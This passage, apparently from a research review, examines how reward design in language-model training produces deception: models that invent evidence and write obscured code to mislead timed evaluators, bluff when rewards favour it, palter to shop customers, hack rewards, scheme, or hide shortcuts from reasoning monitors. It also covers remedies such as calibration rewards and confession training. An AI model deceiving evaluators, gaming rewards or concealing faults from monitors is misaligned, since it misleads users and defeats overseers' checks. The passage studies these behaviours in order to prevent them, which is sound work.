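Grading practices also encourage models to answer when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* repeats it. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly therefore scores 0.2 points more on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance, so training for a higher score teaches it to guess.

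A penalty for errors can make "I don't know" the better answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. The 20% guess now loses 2.2 points on average, so a model that estimates its chances accurately will decline to answer.

This incentive affects whether a model answers, which is separate from how much confidence it states. A model could honestly guess and add that it is only 20% sure, but right-or-wrong grading gives it no reason to add that. How such grading affects bluffing is part of the wider problem of reward design.

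Overconfidence can therefore arise without raters. Replacing preferences with a program that checks answers would remove the reward for sounding sure, but sharpening and the incentive to guess would remain.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence after each answer and made that number part of the reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

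Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of p.

If a guess has a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.04 when the model states 20% confidence and −0.45 when it states 90%. When the model states its confidence honestly, the average reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

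The logarithmic score, another standard penalty for bad confidence, lacks this property. It also rewards honest probabilities, but it can give a model a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best one. Suppose the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving it with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with zero confidence, would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

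The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained a second language model as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model was right.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
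|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only (RLVR) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same model with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On new tasks, it more than halved the error compared with RLVR, though Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error of 0.21 is still high. The model also sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be right.

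The confidence analysis lengthened HotpotQA responses to 249 tokens, compared with 92 for RLVR. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis and state only a number, responses shrank to 113 tokens and ECE rose to 0.09. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

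Accuracy may fall more on harder problems. Ma and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3 8B and compared it with RLVR, asking both models to state their confidence. Average accuracy on the five sets of mathematics problems was 57.4% with RLVR and 56.5% with this reward, while ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.139. On the 2024 contest, however, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. The contest is short and its scores are noisy, but accuracy also fell on one coding benchmark, from 32.0% to 26.7%.

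This doesn't contradict Damani's proof, which concerns the best possible outcome, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues argue that for an overconfident model, the changes that most improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. They therefore reward the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer earn a reward for correctness, and only the confidence statement earns one for calibration. The target for the stated confidence is a mixture of whether that answer was right and how often the model solved the problem across several attempts. A model trained this way reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, so much of the conflict seems avoidable.

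Any such reward requires a known correct answer for each training question. These answers are easy to get for trivia and mathematics, but much harder for personal advice or open scientific questions.

### Rescaling confidence after training

Developers can also correct a model's confidence afterwards without changing the model. The most common method is temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of the model's probabilities by one constant, then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. A constant below 1 makes the model less confident. Developers choose the constant by fitting the model's confidence to a set of questions with known answers.

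Temperature scaling takes very little work and can help a lot. In Tian and colleagues' tests on science questions, it cut the ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence from 0.201 to 0.084, but that of ChatGPT's sampled answers only from 0.256 to 0.180. On trivia, where GPT-4's stated confidence was already well calibrated, rescaling made it slightly worse.

A single constant usually can't undo sharpening. In the earlier example, training turned a 70% answer into a 94.5% one, and a constant of about 0.3 brings it back to 70%. But the same training would turn a 60% answer into a 92% one and a 90% answer into a 98.5% one, and the same constant would bring the first down to 67% and the second to 78%. The average confidence looks reasonable again, but the model is now underconfident in its best answers and overconfident in its weakest.

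More flexible methods can do better. Sahoo used 200 labelled questions to fit matrix scaling, which makes a separate adjustment for each combination of answer options. It reduced ECE by 40% to 64% in all three models and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 in the model trained on planted wrong answers. Sahoo interprets the remaining error as lasting damage because the control model reached 0.037. That interpretation is weak because the original model's error was still higher, at 0.060. The method as used here also needs a fixed set of options, which most conversations don't have.

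A correction fitted after training also works only if the model's outputs still contain information about which answers are wrong. Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small classifier on the RLVR model's token probabilities. On the 2024 contest problems, the classifier reduced ECE only from 0.370 to 0.363. The classifier in Damani's experiment was a full language model and did much better, but running a second large model for every answer takes a lot of compute.

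Some methods change the model itself after the main training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averages the parameters of a post-trained model with those of its base model. Some of the averaged models kept accuracy high and were better calibrated than the post-trained model, though they recovered only part of the base model's calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the model and its calibration together, using one objective to reduce overconfidence and another to preserve task performance.

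Rescaling helps a developer who wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, but it does less for the person reading the answer. If a model writes that a drug is definitely safe, lowering a hidden confidence score from 98% to 70% doesn't change the sentence. The user benefits only if the developer shows the corrected number or trains the model to reflect it in its wording.

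## When answers become more convincing but not more correct

Raters miss more errors when an answer sounds assertive, so training on their approval could teach a model to argue better without making it right more often. To test this, researchers need people to judge a model's answers from before and after training, on questions whose correct answers the researchers know.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

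Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this test on reading comprehension and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS and had an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test automatically checks a program's output on one input, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

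The researchers applied reinforcement learning to two small fine-tuned models. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they simulated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

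Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which model had produced an answer.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
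|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at judging correctness. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

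Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and supported it with made-up statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

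Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### How realistic the training was

The evaluators worked under conditions similar to those of much real rating work. At an ordinary speed, a person can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. Wen and colleagues point out that public voters often spend about a minute on a comparison.

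The training was less realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these openings as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by arguing better. In their reruns of the original training, it gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

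They then repeated the training for the general reward, but showed the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer Llama model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

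This is a serious objection to the reading results, but the replication covered only one of the three cases. It also used no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the better-informed model's remaining errors would have fooled people more often.

Chandna and colleagues include a reply from the original team, who say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check a long article for every answer. That is a fair reason to limit the reward model's input, but a weaker one for training a model on questions about text it wasn't given, although the team adds that popular training software often cuts long inputs.

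The programming result holds up better. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt it explains most of the effect. However, the programming reward came from a weak automatic check and involved no preferences. A developer who replaces raters with too few tests could therefore get the same persuasive errors.

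### Indifference to the truth

Liang and colleagues describe the behaviour of their simulated shop's assistant after RLHF as "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They measure it with a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation, across many statements, between the model's belief and its claim. The belief is the probability the model gives to the statement being true when asked in multiple-choice form, and the claim is 1 if the model told the customer the statement was true and 0 if it didn't.

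Suppose the model gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having a feature. If it claims the feature only for the first two, the index is 0.01. If it also claims it for the third, the index rises to 0.35. If it lies consistently and claims the feature only for the last two, the index is 0.01 again, because its claims still depend on its probabilities. The sign of r distinguishes this model from an honest one.

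The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. When the product data didn't specify whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed it did 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% of the time after.

Liang and colleagues also used a language model to look for four kinds of misleading talk:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent praise with no useful content.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
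- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, usually by leaving something out.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

All four increased, by much more in the shop than in two other sets of test questions:

| Increase after RLHF | Shop | Advice from 100 assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
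| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Paltering also became more harmful. In a regression on how well customers' purchases served them, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed just above 0.5. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the model correctly named one at $302. After training, it recommended one at $268 that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the product data didn't specify its filter.

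The counts of misleading talk are rough. When ten people judged each answer, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though the language model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

One problem with the index is that its belief question allows only yes or no, even when the product data leaves the feature unspecified and the right answer is that nobody knows. Another is that it relies on a correlation, which is informative only if the model's beliefs vary. Liang and colleagues report scores of 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.952 for GPT-4o mini on a test in which every product had a stated flaw. An honest model would believe the flaw existed and disclose it every time, leaving almost no variation to correlate, so a score near 1 isn't good evidence of indifference on this test. The correlations printed beside these scores,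 −0.13 and −0.48, also don't fit the formula, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The shop result is more reliable because the products differ and it compares versions of the same model.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a response to an earlier paper, objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. The objection affects the index's name more than its use, because a weaker link between what a model says and what it says when asked directly is a problem whether or not the model has intentions.

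### Lost knowledge or changed reporting

If a model still has the right information when it misleads someone, the problem is in what it reports, and a better reward, a different prompt or a change to its internals might restore honest answers. If training has destroyed the information, better incentives could at most teach the model to admit ignorance, and the developer would have to teach it the facts again.

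In the shop experiment, the model's claims changed much more than its measured beliefs, which suggests that training mainly affected what the model reported. But the model only had to read the product data in its prompt, so this was an easier test of whether knowledge survives training than one using facts learned in pretraining.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internals of base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training didn't change where the models store facts. The direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones also stayed very similar. The direction associated with refusing requests did change, so the method can evidently detect changes.

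In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether the right answer is still available when a model agrees with a mistaken user. They chose questions that three post-trained models answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. They then looked for the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) responsible for the switch.

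Around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to influence the position where the model forms its answer. The model began to retrieve an answer only at layer 17. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

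The right answers came back without any retraining, which is good evidence that the knowledge had survived. But the researchers had picked questions the models could answer, and they didn't compare models before and after preference training, so the experiment can't show whether that training destroys other knowledge.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows experimentally that a probe can still read the truth inside a model that reinforcement learning has taught to bluff.

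Even if a model retains its knowledge, it may not be concealing a belief when it agrees with a user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. Models deferred to users even when no approval was at stake, and the components that support deference also help them update on information from other sources. If that is right, rewarding models for admitting what they "really" believe would not address the problem, and training should instead teach them to weigh evidence better.

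The errors that Wen and colleagues studied may reflect knowledge the model never had, rather than knowledge it lost or concealed. A probing method that had detected deliberately sabotaged programs in another model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, did little better than chance on the model they trained. Perhaps that model hid its errors in a way the probe couldn't detect, but a small model may be unable to tell that its program is wrong. In the reading task, it usually wasn't given enough of the passage to determine the answer. A better reward can't bring out missing knowledge, but it could train the model to express doubt instead of inventing a quotation.

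### The limits of reading a model's beliefs

Preference training can sharpen the token probabilities that researchers use to measure a model's belief. An index based on those probabilities would then show a stronger belief, even if the model had learned nothing new about the question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. A comparison before and after training is therefore more convincing if several ways of asking the question give the same result.

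The results of internal measurements depend on which part of the model researchers examine. Chen and colleagues found that the later attention heads encode whichever answer the model is about to give. A probe placed there would detect the user's wrong answer and suggest that the model's belief had changed, even though disabling a few earlier heads restores the right answer. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Interventions such as disabling heads provide stronger evidence because they show whether a component affects the answer.

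These methods also work best on short factual claims with one right answer. Paltering is harder to test for, because each sentence may be true and the model may represent it as true. An example is the salesman recommending the cheaper vacuum cleaner without mentioning the missing filter specification. Paltering increased most in the shop and did the most harm to customers, but a probe that separates true statements from false ones could miss it.

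## Changing what is rewarded

If the reward favours agreement, training pushes an initially honest model away from honesty. A better reward removes that pressure, and optimisation can then make the model more honest. According to the formulas of Shapira and colleagues, a little optimisation makes a model less sycophantic when corrections receive a higher reward on average than endorsements. Wen and colleagues provide some experimental support for this with models they rewarded for actual correctness.

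Developers mostly turn to raters for questions whose answers they can't check, which makes it hard to design a better reward. A penalty on agreement needs a way to detect false beliefs, and a reward for accurate confidence needs an answer key. Researchers have looked for other information to base rewards on, including the consequences of an answer and the model's own account of what it did.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

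A customer who rates a shop assistant at the end of a conversation hasn't received the product yet, so the rating partly reflects what the assistant led the customer to expect. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by raising expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting the rating later, once the evaluator has seen how things turned out. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them.

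Their main test was a simulated shop like the one in their experiments on "bullshit". The assistant sees the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer, played by another language model, has to ask about the features and buys one product or none. In ordinary RLHF, a simulated judge then compares two conversations and picks the one with the better service. The hindsight version differs only in that the judge first learns the outcome, for instance that the television lacks the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

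The researchers also calculated how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when $300 would have been enough scores 0.75.

Training Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but pushed the average purchase score below zero, meaning customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. Training it with hindsight raised both measures, and the average purchase score ended above zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the model trained with hindsight said none did.

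The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's description of the product. Exaggeration may still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't make the television better when it arrives. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant's words don't affect those mistakes.

Training on shopping conversations alone also improved the model's results on public tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, while ordinary RLHF made them worse than before training. In a study with real participants, people made better decisions and were more satisfied when they used the hindsight-trained model.

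A shop is a favourable setting, though, because the product data show whether a purchase was suitable. A simulator that reproduces a common misconception about a food supplement might simulate a recovery, and the judge would then reward the bad advice. Hindsight removes the incentive to manipulate expectations, but it can't supply facts that the simulator lacks. It also rewards good outcomes, which are not quite the same as honesty. The assistant loses no reward for a false statement that steers the customer to the right product, and agreeing with a user's wrong date for a battle may have no consequences to simulate.

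### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed for surveys in 2004, rewards honest answers without requiring anyone to know the correct ones. Respondents answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so they should expect the group to underestimate it. Answering honestly therefore gives them the best chance of a higher reward.

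Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as a reward. Their "respondents" are 64 responses that one model gives to the same true-or-false question, after a user has stated a view. Each response contains an answer and a predicted percentage for "true". Its reward is

ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) − KL(actual shares ‖ this response's prediction)

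The predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions, and the KL term penalises a response for predicting badly.

Suppose the user insists that a false claim is true, 60% of the responses say "false", and every response predicts an even split. Answering "false" scores ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and answering "true" scores ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, and both lose a further 0.02 because the prediction was inaccurate. Training therefore makes "false" more likely. But if 60% had agreed with the user, training would have made agreement more likely. The method relies on the predictions improving during training, because agreement is no longer rewarded once the responses accurately predict how common it is. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise briefly before it fell, and it did in four of the five runs they checked.

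In a large enough group with good predictions, an honest answer provably earns more reward on average than one that copies the user. The proof doesn't establish that training on this reward makes a model less sycophantic.

In the main experiment, SmolLM3 3B was trained on 800 questions and tested on another 100. The share of answers that changed when the user stated a view fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct-answer labels or human ratings.

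The result didn't carry over well to other models. On the same test with an ordinary prompt, sycophancy barely changed in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, although Qwen3 showed little to begin with. A fifth model, Phi-3, eventually gave the same answer whether or not the user had expressed a view. This would count as perfect resistance to pressure, but its accuracy had fallen to about 50%, so the researchers used the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand. The results were better in five-turn conversations, where all five models held out longer on average before giving in, and the improvement was statistically significant in three.

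The theory also leaves part of the main result unexplained. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of the predictions, which doesn't depend on the answer, sycophancy still fell by almost 14 points, and they can't explain why. They trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences could be noise.

Fine-tuning on examples with known answers worked slightly better and took about one-eightieth of the computation, so a developer who has correct answers should use them. The truth serum is more interesting for questions without an answer key, but it can only encourage the model to report its own belief. If that belief is wrong, the reward preserves the error, and the model's answer would be honest but not much help to the user.

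### Making honesty the better bet

A model can learn to bluff even when no rater sets its reward. Bottman and Oblomkov studied how this happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program sets the reward. Their November 2026 results show how the size of a reward can determine whether a model stays honest, though they are not about preference training.

In one task, a model has to say whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that. Tests can't establish that a function is correct, so the model receives a reward b for answering "correct" without any check. It receives r for a working counterexample and nothing for a failed one.

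On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a counterexample earns r only when the model finds one, which happens with probability p. The honest attempt therefore pays better on average when

p × r / b > 1

If p = 0.7 and b = 1, r has to exceed 1.43. With r = 1.2, an attempt earns 0.84 on average, which is less than b, so the model learns to call buggy functions correct even though it could expose the bug 70% of the time.

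Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven combinations of models and tasks, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They measured honesty as the share of cases, such as buggy functions, in which the model did not bluff. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, but in six of the seven combinations they found a lower ratio at which this happened.

The ratio isn't the whole story, however. These are the results for the two code models, with the payment r that each ratio would require if p were 0.7 and b were 1:

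| p × r / b | r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.36 | The models end up bluffing |
| 1.25 | 1.79 | Honesty falls almost to zero, then starts to recover |
| 2 | 2.86 | Honesty survives, and the models judge correct functions about as well as before |
| 3 | 4.29 | The models call about half of the correct functions buggy |

The early dip at 1.25 comes from the correct functions in the training data. "Correct" is the right answer for those, so the model quickly learns to give it more often, including for buggy functions. Once the model answers correctly for most correct functions, this effect fades and the higher reward for honest attempts becomes the stronger influence. The dip disappeared when Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model on buggy functions alone, but by step 30 that model was calling every correct function buggy.

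Rewarding counterexamples too heavily causes a similar problem. At a ratio of 3, training pushes the models so strongly towards answering "buggy" that they also give this answer for more of the correct functions. One model recognised 80% of correct functions before training and only 45% afterwards, and the other fell from 74% to 52%. A developer who measured honesty only on buggy functions would have missed this, because the models' scores there were excellent.

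Models can sometimes recover from a ratio slightly below 1, because they get better at the honest task during training. At 0.95 on one of the logic tasks, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no check on whether the attempt was valid. All nine of these runs below the threshold collapsed. The check matters because it rewards the model for getting better at the honest task.

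This suggests a schedule the researchers call "generous, then cut". The developer starts with a high payoff for honest attempts, waits for the model's success rate to rise, and then lowers the payoff to a level that would have made the original model bluff. On the harder logic task, training with a reward for valid proofs alone raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%. The researchers then set r at 1.39 times b, which gives a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. The improved model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The original model, trained at the same payoff from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at no more than 47%.

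The schedule was not tested on code, where a lower reward would be most useful because a high one makes the model call correct functions buggy. All the models had fewer than four billion parameters, and each code result comes from a single run.

The same rule limits how heavily a reward should penalise wrong answers when "I don't know" scores zero. If a model is right 70% of the time, answering has the higher expected score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.3 times the reward for a right one. A harsher penalty could teach the model to claim ignorance on questions it can usually answer, which is also dishonest.

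A rater who accepts "this code is fine" without checking it also rewards an unverified claim. This suggests that preference training should give more reward to claims that come with evidence, and that somebody should check the evidence. But when the reward comes from raters, nobody sets b or r directly, so a developer would have to estimate them from the reward model's scores.

### Rewarding admissions separately

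An answer may break the rules and still earn a high reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model, when asked afterwards, produces a "confession" to report whether it broke any instructions or took an unintended shortcut. OpenAI presents the work as an early proof of concept.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 with ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they added confession training 25% of the time. In those cases the model did the task, then reported on its own compliance, and the training applied to the report instead of the task. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, another account of the work, says the resulting model revealed its breaches when asked.

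The reward for the confession has to be separate from the reward for the answer. Suppose a shortcut earns the model 1 point and admitting it loses that point. The model then scores highest by not admitting it. If the admission can't reduce the reward for the answer and earns a point of its own, the model scores highest by admitting the shortcut. Admitting shortcuts may be easier to teach than never taking them, because the model keeps what it earned on the task.

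A confession doesn't make the original answer more honest, so a user who reads only the answer is still misled. The method mainly helps developers and anyone else who asks for the report. It also depends on the model recognising its own fault. If a model agrees with a mistaken user because it gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence, it may have nothing to confess. Paltering could be missed for a similar reason, since every sentence in the answer may be true.

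### Rewarding honest traits

Developers can also write criteria for honest behaviour and have an AI judge reward responses that meet them. In Meta's experiments, training a small model with rubrics for values such as social harmony made it agree inappropriately. At OpenAI in June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues instead tried criteria that reward truthfulness and other good traits, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

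They listed 15 traits. Truthfulness, for instance, means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports, and "metacognitive transparency" means making assumptions and uncertainty visible. A language model then wrote difficult conversations for each trait in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, along with criteria for judging the replies. In one conversation, a user is about to publish an article and asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real. A good reply retracts the claim plainly and invents no new citations.

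These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard data alone, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests and scored 9.1 points higher on average across all 53. The tests covered topics such as deception, sycophancy and health advice, and included MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant. Scores fell significantly on three tests, which the paper doesn't name.

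In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of good traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. Since both models trained on the same conversations, the difference evidently came from what the judge rewarded.

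The effect also spread between subjects. A model that received only health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests, most of them unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, versus 14% for the comparison model. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that this initially surprised them and partly inspired the study.

Some of the improvement came from the new model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When the researchers compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the new model was still better on 19 of 20 tests. But the improvement almost disappeared on two of the tests closest to honesty, which check for deception in a model's written reasoning and for scheming, so refusals may account for most of the gain on those two.

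The gains were also smaller on realistic data, averaging 3.6 points across 16 tests built from real user traffic. That is still encouraging for a change to 5% of the data, and it is probably a better guide to what users would notice than the 9.1-point average.

An AI judge has many of the same limits as a human one. It can tell whether an answer admits uncertainty, but it may not be able to tell whether that much is justified. If it can't check a medical claim, it may reward an answer that sounds careful over one that is right. The broad improvements on independently written tests suggest that this wasn't the main effect here, but stronger optimisation might make it a bigger problem.

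### Rewards that entrench or hide a fault

Correct answers and good judges are expensive, so developers often have a model learn from its own outputs. In consistency training, the model learns to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt, or to prefer the answers it is most confident in. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether such training reduces or worsens existing faults.

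They first trained open models to have a fault. Some learned to exploit flaws in how a task is graded (reward hacking), and others learned to give harmful advice in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment). To produce sycophancy, they trained models on mathematics problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. Many of the models then confirmed wrong answers as well. Shapira's formulas leave out this kind of spillover.

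The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Reward hacking fell in 63% of the runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. The method with the largest effects trains a model's internal activations to stay the same when a misleading cue appears in the prompt. It reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but increased sycophancy by 19.

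Africa and Mani think the difference lies in how stable each fault is. Models exploit grading flaws in many different ways, which consistency training disrupts. Sycophantic answers nearly all follow the same pattern of agreement and praise, so consistency training reinforces it. When the researchers retrained the models on one of their own answers per question, sycophancy hardly changed. It rose when they selected the answer the model was most confident in, or had the model revise its draft.

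Earlier researchers had found that similar methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that those researchers started with models that usually answered honestly when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so training for consistency extended the honest answers to prompts with misleading cues. Africa and Mani's own models were already sycophantic. When they compared Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base models they had made sycophantic, but hardly changed in the versions Meta had already post-trained. Developers should therefore deal with sycophancy before they train a model to be consistent.

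A new reward can also hide a fault. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Both would look like success to anyone who read only the reasoning.

The same thing can happen with any detector, because optimisation favours whatever faults the detector misses. Confession training is meant to avoid this by rewarding the model for disclosing a fault, whereas a penalty on written reasoning discourages disclosure.

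Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned to hide its misbehaviour by measuring how well another AI model could detect misbehaviour from the written reasoning in three sets of tests. Detection was at least as good as for the comparison model in all three, and on the scheming test the score rose from 0.74 to 0.91 (where 1 is perfect). The model also schemed less often on that test, in 39% of cases compared with 68%. Developers need this kind of check when a fault becomes rarer after they change the reward, because the fault may only have become harder to see.

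## Instilling honesty before post-training

A developer who can't fully correct the reward can still change the model before the reward is applied. If a model almost never endorses a false belief when preference training begins, there will be few such answers for the reward to reinforce. Several teams now try to teach models good behaviour before post-training, usually by training them on machine-written documents about how an AI behaves and why.

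The idea of acting this early is a few years old. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining. That approach still relies on preferences, so early training isn't automatically free of raters' tastes. The newer methods mostly start from a developer's written description of good behaviour.

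### Why the starting point matters

In the idealised theory of Shapira and colleagues, preference training adds a fixed amount, β × b, to the log-odds that a model endorses a false belief, where β is the optimisation pressure and b is the bonus for agreement. How often the model endorses the belief after training therefore depends on how often it did so before.

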